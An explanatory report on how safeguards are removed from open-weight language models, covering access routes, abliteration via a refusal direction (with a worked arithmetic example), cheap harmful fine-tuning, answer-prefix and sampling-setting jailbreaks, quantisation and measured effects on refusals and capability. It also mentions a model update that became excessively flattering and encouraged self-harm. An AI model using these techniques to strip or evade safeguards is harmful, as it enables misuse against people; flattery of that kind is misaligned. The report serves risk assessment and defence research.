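# Removing safeguards from openly released AI models, and what ordinary users can reach

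## What protects a model, and what each kind of access lets a user change

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the learned numbers that turn a user's text into a reply. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let the public use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Many people also call them "open source", but this is usually a loose use of the term because most of the developers publish neither the training data nor the training code.

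Both kinds of developer train their models to decline harmful requests, and many also add filters and monitoring. Publishing the weights immediately removes some of these protections and leaves others in place, where users can alter them. How much protection a user encounters depends on how they access the model.

### One request, three routes

Suppose someone asks DeepSeek-R1 for help breaking into another person's email account. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this model in January 2025. People can use it through the company's service, call it from their own software, or download it.

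In the consumer app, the model may refuse the request because its safety training taught it to decline harmful ones. This training is a model-level safeguard because its effects are stored in the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes a further check that DeepSeek uses. After each exchange, software compares the user's words with a list of risky terms. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to a different model, DeepSeek-V3, along with written safety standards, and the system can retract the exchange based on that review. A provider can also keep records of an account's requests and close the account. Filters, monitoring and account bans are system-level safeguards because they operate outside the model.

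A developer API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own program send the same request. The request bypasses the app and anything the provider built into it, but it still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can filter it, log it and cut the customer off. The provider chooses whether to do this as strictly as in the app.

A self-hosted copy of a model runs on hardware the user owns or rents. There is no list of risky terms or reviewing model to screen requests or replies, and no account. Only the model's safety training might stop it from answering.

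DeepSeek measured how much its outer check contributes. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, translated them into English for a total of 1,120 questions, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions on its own and 8.5% with the outer check. The check, which does not come with the download, therefore eliminated about two thirds of the unsafe answers. It also raised the rate of flat rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%.

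These are the developer's own figures for a model from early 2025, and the questions ranged from drug manufacture to marital ethics, so they do not specifically measure dangerous help. They do show why published safety scores should be read with care. DeepSeek compared R1 with rival closed models, whose scores reflected any outer checks their providers ran. A score like that measures the whole service, so it is a poor guide to how the weights would behave alone.

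### Why the outer protections stay with the developer

A filter is a separate program that runs before or after the model. It is not part of the weights, so whoever runs the weights decides whether to run the filter too. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it valuable for developers to publish filters alongside their models, but call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains the same judgement about content filters.

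Developers can't monitor people who run a downloaded model, because those people send them no queries and need no account with them. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, automatically screens queries for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. A provider can also add a watermark showing provenance as its servers generate text or images, but someone running the model at home can leave that step out.

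A developer can patch or recall a model only if it controls the copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It has no equivalent remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released that August and that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned at release that determined attackers could use fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. It also said that some businesses would need "extra safeguards in order to replicate the system-level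 protections" of its own products.

Sites that host model downloads can delete a model's page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Deletion does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version may not replace those copies either, because downstream users decide whether to install it.

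*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, examines which safeguards a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. Tse and colleagues reviewed an existing risk framework for advanced models and found that its main measures for medium-risk models were identity checks on customers, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs. All of these depend on the developer controlling the connection between user and model. They write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is slightly too strong, since they also recommend keeping hazardous material out of the training data, and a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

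A developer can delay losing control of a model by releasing it in stages. Z.AI says it first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any stage before the last. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot make the model closed again.

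### What each route allows

People mostly discuss access through apps, APIs and downloads, but three other routes matter as much for removing safeguards. A fine-tuning service lets a customer train a private copy of a model that stays on the provider's computers. A third-party host is a company other than the developer that runs an open-weight model and sells access to it. A modified copy is a model that somebody has already altered and published.

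| Route | What the user can change | What the provider can see | What anyone can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The wording of requests, and whatever settings the app offers | Conversations and the account behind them | The account, the model version or the whole service |
| Developer API | Requests, standing instructions and the software around the model | Requests and the customer's account, though not always the person typing | The customer's access, the model version or the whole service |
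| Fine-tuning service | The behaviour of a private copy, through training examples | The training examples and later requests | The private copy and the customer's access to it |
| Third-party host | Whatever the host permits | The host can see requests; the original developer cannot | The host can drop the customer or the model; the developer cannot recall the weights |
| Self-hosted original | Instructions, filters and the weights themselves | Nothing | The download page, but no copy that a user already holds |
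| Downloaded modified copy | Everything that a self-hosted original allows, starting from refusals that someone else has weakened | Nothing | The download page, but no copy that a user already holds |

Closed access does not guarantee that the model-level safeguard stays as the developer made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes the fine-tuning service as closed access because the weights never leave the provider, but Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safety training with the examples they supply. The provider can still inspect those examples and delete the fine-tuned model.

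When a third party hosts a model, the system-level safeguards depend on the host rather than the developer. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add a risk control system like its own. If a host ignores this advice, its customers get roughly what a self-hosted copy would give them, without needing their own hardware.

### Who counts as an ordinary user

Whether these routes matter in practice depends on who can use them, and "ordinary user" needs limits of skill, money and hardware.

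In terms of skill, Tse and colleagues define ordinary users as people who do not modify weights. They use existing software for running models, published jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) and other ready-made tools. The next group, skilled developers, fine-tune or edit models with public tools on a single machine. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses five levels. A "basic" actor types into existing interfaces, an "intermediate" one runs a model independently, and only an "expert", at the fourth level, changes the weights. Someone who can install a model at home but could not alter it is therefore ordinary for Tse and colleagues but already intermediate for Zhang. Tse and colleagues' wider definition suits the question of removed safeguards better, because installing a model now only requires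 following instructions. By that definition, an ordinary user can install software and download a file, but does not write training code or edit weights.

For money, Zhang's lowest band is a budget under $1,000, which is a reasonable ceiling for a private person acting alone.

Hardware limits which models a person can run. OpenAI published two sizes of gpt-oss. The smaller, a 12.8-gibibyte file, runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. The larger fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor of the kind built for data centres. Few private people own one, but they can rent one by the hour. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. That reasoning holds for people who want to run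 or retrain such a model themselves. It is weaker for people who use one through a third-party host, although the host can see their requests.

### Possible, within reach, or already done

In arguments about open weights, people often conflate three questions: whether anyone at all can remove a model's refusals, whether an ordinary user can, and whether someone has already done it and published the result.

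Hardly anyone disputes that safeguards can be removed. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at most make removing them sufficiently laborious.

There is less agreement about ordinary users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and Zhang supports this view by placing weight changes at the fourth of five levels. But that level includes both abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that its internal signal for refusing no longer takes effect, and pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of building a model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the difficulty of pre-training is no evidence that abliteration is difficult.

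The skill needed to remove safeguards protects a model less once modified copies are available. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result, as Tse and colleagues point out, and ordinary users can then download it and need only the skill to run a model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. An ordinary user's remaining practical obstacles are finding a copy that still works well and having a machine that can run it.

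People often use evidence on one of these questions to answer another. When machine-learning researchers remove a model's refusals in a laboratory, they show that removal is possible, but a novice may still be unable to do it. A survey showing that few people can fine-tune a model would offer little reassurance if a copy without refusals were already online.

### Why people want open weights

Open models also appeal to users largely because no provider stands between them and the model. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines can keep its records away from outside companies and use the model where the internet connection is poor. Open models also typically cost less to use, and an organisation that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt an existing one to legal drafting, medical notes or a language that the large developers neglect.

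Researchers also need the weights because some work on how models function internally is impossible through an API. Casper and colleagues give the example of R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most capable of its day. Security teams can also inspect and adapt a model for their own defence.

Open models also offer independence. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for them. BetaKit's *the new ai battle line is drawn* reports that a July 2026 industry letter, posted by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, made the commercial case that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. A customer who holds the weights also keeps the model if its developer raises prices or shuts down the service.

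Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that developers cannot revoke or update increasingly capable weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run all kinds of models and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their stated positions still overlap. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* quotes Amodei as calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denying that Anthropic ever sought a ban. The two sides disagree about which models are dangerous enough to withhold. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released in stages the month before, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

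## Why trained refusals can be removed

A downloaded model comes without its developer's filters and monitoring, so trained refusal is the main protection left. Developers invest heavily in it, but it is fragile because safety training changes a small part of a model's behavior and leaves most of what the model learned earlier intact.

### The knowledge stays in the weights

A developer builds a language model in two main stages. During pre-training, the model learns about chemistry, software and other subjects by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The developer then trains it on a far smaller set of examples to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This second stage changes how the model responds to requests for malicious code but does little to the programming knowledge already in its weights.

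*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a study of one common safety-training method, reviews earlier experiments in which later training made only slight, localised changes to a model's weights. In one of them, deleting a carefully chosen 3% of the weights undid the safety training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compares Meta's Llama models before and after safety training, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. After the training, safe and unsafe instructions produced separate clusters of internal activity. The models had learned to distinguish the two kinds of request, which is different from losing the ability to answer them.

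An experiment with code gives more direct evidence. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, wanted insecure programs for training software that detects security flaws, so they asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to add a well-known database vulnerability to safe code. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, refused every time. After the researchers used abliteration on it, refusals fell to zero or nearly zero, and the model added the flaw successfully in 88% to 97% of attempts, depending on the set of programs. The edit contained no information about database security, so the model must already have had the ability.

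The exception is material that a developer filtered out of the pre-training data, which the model never learned.

### The first words of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on the request and everything it has written so far, so the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training works mostly by changing that opening. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model that Meta released in 2023, and its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

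The opening words of a refusal can prevent most harmful answers by themselves. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Instructions for a crime rarely follow an apology in ordinary text, and the model had already learned this from pre-training. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making an apology the likely opening.

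To find out how far into an answer the training reaches, Qi and colleagues prepared a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. At every position in these answers, they compared what the model predicted next before and after its safety training. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) × log [ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

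- D(k) is the divergence at position k in the answer.
- x is the harmful request.
- y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer that comes before position k.
- v is a possible next token, and Σᵥ adds up the results for all of them.
- π_base is the probability that the model gave to v before safety training, and π_aligned is the probability afterwards. The vertical bar means "given".

The divergence is zero if the two versions make the same predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90. Training changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2. If training only changed the probabilities of two tokens at a later position from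 0.50 each to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence at that position would be about 0.005.

In both the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence between the versions with and without safety training was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the other would have. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

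Ordinary tests can easily miss this weakness. The probability that a model writes a whole harmful answer is the probability that it writes the first token multiplied by the probability that it writes the rest after that token. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the probability of the first token. A tester who sends plain requests will then see almost no harmful answers, even if the probability of the rest following that token is still close to one.

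Common training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, the model soon opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal. It then almost never produces the harmful continuations that the scoring system would penalize.

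Developers can train a model to return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on artificial answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. Afterwards, when an answer was started with five harmful tokens, the model produced harmful text only 2.8% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of safety training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. These results matter most when an attacker can influence only the text. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, and Qi and colleagues found that their further-trained model was still vulnerable to training on harmful examples.

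A model can continue a harmful answer even while its internal activity contains a signal that the content is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to read this signal partway through an answer, by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The signal at that marker became clearer as the answer went on, even though the model's tendency to refuse is concentrated at the start.

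### A compact signal for refusal

While a model processes a request, each layer passes on a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of these activations that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones. The result is a direction, a particular combination of changes across the whole list. They did this for 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

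To test the direction, they first erased it from the activations while each model read and answered 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but now refused far fewer. They then added the direction while the models handled 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

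The second test matters because erasing part of a model's activity might stop refusals simply by damaging the model. Damage could not explain why adding the same direction makes the model refuse requests it otherwise would not. Together, the tests show that the direction helps cause refusals.

For example, suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the average was (4, −3) for harmless requests and (7, 1) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

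Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the amount of this direction in the harmful activation: 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Removing that amount means subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), which leaves (4, −3). The rest of the model then processes the harmful request as it would a harmless one. Conversely, adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation gives (7, 1). Neither step changes the component at right angles to the direction. In a real model, that component would carry other information, such as the subject of the request.

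In a real model, the direction usually also includes some activity from harmless requests, so erasing it can disturb ordinary answers.

Abliteration builds the same subtraction permanently into the weights. It requires no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimated the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. They tested edited models on a separate set of 159 harmful requests. The three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of them. The result for the smallest Llama 2 model depended on its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. It complied with 79.9% of the requests without that prompt and only 22.6% with it. Its remaining refusals therefore depended largely on instructions that anyone running the model can delete.

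Arditi and colleagues say their work shows that such a direction exists, but they leave open what it represents. It could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They also warn that the finding may not hold for larger or later models.

### More than one direction

Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions in every model it examines. Any combination of the directions in a set also controls refusal, as long as none has a negative weight. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. In their experiments, a jailbreak could suppress a model's refusal while the model still internally recognised the request as harmful.

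Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question lacks necessary details or they cannot perform a task. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, so the directions overlapped but were clearly different.

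Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, and the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information. When the researchers erased the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A complicated internal structure therefore gives little protection if one fairly simple edit can disable safety refusals.

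Newer models might still resist such edits better if their training spreads refusal more widely. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, using 972 harmful requests. After edits that erase directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a different method, which adjusts the weights without looking for a direction, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Some newer models retained more refusals, but Young found no general trend towards resistance.

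Young gave every edit the same limited search and mostly ran each one only once, so chance could account for many of the differences. The remaining refusals are also weak evidence of what a more persistent person could achieve. Young tested eight modified copies of the same models that other people had published, and four of them refused fewer requests than the study's best version. In one case, the published copy refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version.

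### Further training, deliberate and accidental

Fine-tuning on only a few examples can also undo refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which cost less than $0.20 through the company's fine-tuning service. On a separate test of 330 requests, the share of answers with the worst possible harm rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The same ten examples raised the share for Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. Ten examples can teach a model to stop refusing, but they are too few to teach it the subject matter of 330 requests in 11 categories of harm.

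A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues helps explain why further training can remove refusals so quickly. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training had also had most of its effect.

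The researchers tested this explanation by repeating the training with a penalty for large changes to the first five tokens. Harmful answers then made up 4.6% of responses, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could build this penalty into its customers' training runs, but someone training a downloaded model can leave it out.

Refusals can also weaken when nobody intends it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained models for a single pass on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. One collection raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and another raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with the first collection and from 0.6% to 12.1% with the second. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat to answer questions about images raised its rate from zero to 18.8%.

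Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training that rewards it only for being helpful may make it less likely to refuse. A business that adapts a model to its own work could lose some safeguards without noticing, because the model would do the new task well and the business might never test it with harmful requests.

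Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but the effect varies widely and is sometimes too small to matter. In the 2024 experiments, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training it on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. The rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3% on both tasks.

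Deliberately removing refusals from large models was already cheap in 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, with a budget of less than $200 and a single graphics processor. The version with 70 billion weights then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its performance on two general benchmarks.

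By 2026, researchers could do this to a newer model of the same size with 64 harmful examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of tests for tampering, scored the resulting answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the version with 8 billion weights scored 0.83, so the larger model was no harder to alter.

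Abliteration has become quicker too. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that an automated tool can do it in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough, though that can only be true of small models.

### What removal costs in accuracy and coherence

Editing a model's weights to remove refusals might also damage its other abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested for this by giving the original and edited models the same standard tests. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores for general knowledge, science questions and mathematics rose or fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

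A similar pattern appeared in 2026 in an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that users had downloaded about 216,000 times. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across dozens of subjects, it scored 83.78%, compared with 84.44% for the original, a difference small enough to be chance. On TruthfulQA, its score fell from 40.27% to 34.52% under one scoring method and from 58.25% to 51.39% under another.

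Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. An edit aimed at refusals could therefore affect these answers more than others. The edit may also make a model more agreeable and so more likely to choose a popular answer. Either way, the edit affects people with no harmful purpose. One TruthfulQA question asks whether juice fasts detoxify the body, and the modified copy is more likely than the original to get questions of this kind wrong. The publisher of this copy described it as crude, so some of the loss may come from careless work rather than from abliteration itself.

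These tests are multiple-choice, except for the mathematics test, which asks for written-out solutions to short problems. They therefore provide little evidence of whether a model can still write a long, coherent answer. Arditi and colleagues consider all their own measures of coherence flawed. Code is easier to check because a computer can test whether a program follows the rules of its language. More than 93% of the programs that Carleo and colleagues obtained from their edited models followed those rules.

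Careless or overly aggressive removal can seriously damage a model's capabilities. Young found that one refinement of abliteration reduced refusals further but lowered average capability by 21.4 percentage points in one model and 8.1 points in another. Fine-tuning can do more damage. When Hossain and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give the most harmful-looking answers possible and ignored side effects, its accuracy on a difficult knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

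The researchers could usually avoid such damage. Even when they limited the relative loss on that test to 10%, they found an effective attack on all 21 of the smaller models in their main experiment. Anyone who compares several altered versions and keeps the best can also avoid heavy damage. Defenders cannot count on such damage, because it is a sign of poor technique.

### Lost refusals and usable help

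A model that has lost its refusals will attempt more harmful tasks, but it may not do them well. Researchers often report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A wrong or useless answer can still count toward this rate.

The smallest model in the experiment by Carleo and colleagues, with 3 billion weights, almost never refused to add the security flaw, even before abliteration. But after abliteration it succeeded in only 25% to 48% of attempts, while the model with 7 billion weights succeeded in about 90%. Young cites another experiment, in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

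Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, tested whether modified copies are more useful than the originals for realistic hacking. They compared one DeepSeek model and one GLM model with abliterated copies that other people had published, running each original and its copy on the same tasks in isolated test environments. In 78 tasks, the models had to attack web applications with real, known vulnerabilities. In another 120, they had to create an input that would crash a flawed program.

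The modified DeepSeek copy did 3.85 percentage points worse than the original on the web tasks and 1.67 points better on the crash tasks, but both differences could be due to chance. The two GLM versions solved the same number of web tasks. On the crash tasks, the modified GLM copy solved 36 and the original solved 22, a statistically significant difference. But when an outside provider ran the same 120 tasks with its own versions of the models and its own grading, the original GLM model scored higher.

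Even the one clear gain may not have come from removing refusals. Zabihi and Pelaseyed had another AI model review excerpts from 650 runs of the original models, and it found no refusals. It may have missed some, because the excerpts left out much of the text. But if the original models were already attempting nearly all of these tasks, abliteration had few refusals to remove. It could make a much larger difference to the largest code model that Carleo and colleagues tested, which had refused every request to add the flaw even though it could do so in about nine attempts out of ten.

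## What a self-hosted model does with its default settings

A downloaded model keeps all of its trained refusals if the user never edits its weights. However, the developer may have trained it to decline only some kinds of harmful request, and its refusals can weaken when the software running it gives it different instructions or uses a different method to choose each word. Tests of a model in its default configuration, meaning the settings and safeguards a user gets without changing anything, therefore show what is available to people who don't know how to remove a safeguard.

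### What comes with a download

Most of a model download is the weights, which range from a few gigabytes to hundreds. Smaller files hold what the software needs to use them. One records the conversation format, a set of markers that separate the standing instructions, the user's words and the model's reply. Developers do safety training in this format, so a model may behave less predictably if text is formatted differently. Programs for running models normally apply the right format automatically.

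Developers also recommend settings, such as how much text the model may write and how randomly it should choose its words. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on June 16, 2026, offers two levels of reasoning before an answer, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.AI published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Some other developers' licences forbid harmful uses. Such a ban gives the developer grounds for legal action, but it does not affect whether the model runs or what it answers.

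Organisations that run GLM-5.2 themselves must supply their own access controls, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. A bank might do all of this because it has employees to supervise and regulators to answer to, but a private person running a model alone has little reason to.

### Filters that an operator can add

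Developers can publish a filter as a separate download, usually a small model trained to classify text. The surrounding software sends each request to the filter first, and the filter returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The software then blocks the request or passes it to the main model, and it can check the reply in the same way.

The French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a filter model of this kind, in 2026. It screens text and images against rules the operator writes in plain language, and Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

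Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models, because an operator can choose never to install one. Filters are still useful when the operator and the user are different people. For example, a school that runs a model for its pupils can screen their requests with software the pupils cannot access.

In closed services, this outer layer now accounts for nearly all refusals in some hacking tests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave seven closed models and three open-weight ones 1,290 security assignments each. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider's content filter or from an automatic switch to a different model, and the other 28 came from the models themselves.

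This does not prove that the closed models would have answered without the filters, because Saebo and colleagues ended each run as soon as a filter was triggered, often before the model could refuse.

### Settings that change refusals

A self-hosted model's refusal rate can change even if its weights stay the same, because the person running the model controls its system prompt. In a consumer app, the provider writes that prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting the default prompt from their edited Llama 2 model removed most of the refusals that remained after the edit.

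Instructions affect a model's performance as well as its refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5% to 10% without a short prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature. The software divides the model's score for each possible token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature brings the probabilities of likely and unlikely tokens closer together.

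A higher temperature can weaken refusals because safety training works largely by making a refusal the likely opening. Suppose a model opens with an answer 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, and a higher temperature raises that figure to 9%. Most single attempts would still end in a refusal, but the chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts would rise from about 10% to about 61%. The answer might also be less coherent, because a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common throughout.

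In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues changed only the text-generation settings of 11 open models, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to more than 95%. They tried many settings for each request and kept the most harmful result, so the figure reflects what a persistent user could get, not the effect of changing one setting. They tested models such as Llama 2 and Falcon, which are now several generations old, so the figure is no guide to current models. They also found that training a model on answers generated under varied settings reduced the problem.

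Numerical precision is another setting that affects the model. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16. This rounding, called quantisation, shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, which may determine whether it fits on a machine. The user typically downloads a version that someone else has already rounded.

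Rounding slightly changes the model's predictions. Safety training often makes only small changes to the weights, so rounding could plausibly distort some of them, although it could also make the model refuse some borderline requests. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.AI appears to serve that version to its own users. It confirmed that this version matched Z.AI's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, but those tests didn't measure whether rounding affected refusals. Many self-hosted models are rounded further. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* surveyed servers that their owners had left open to the internet and found that 72% of the model versions it observed used 4-bit formats.

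Published refusal rates for the same weights can differ considerably. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduced a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a refusal score of 47.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the newer model Beam, reports 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b on the same test. The gap could come from different settings or from differences in how the two teams graded the answers. A gap of 14 percentage points for the same model is a reason not to read much into small differences between models.

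Refusal rates sometimes differ much more than that between open-weight models. In the Beam comparison of 13 models, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the biology requests and Beam refused 64.6%. Apart from gpt-oss-120b, none of the others refused more than 35.9%. The model a user chooses can therefore affect refusals more than any setting.

### GLM-5.2 as downloaded

In a detailed government assessment, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the form that a self-hosting user would get. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. CAISI finished the assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17.

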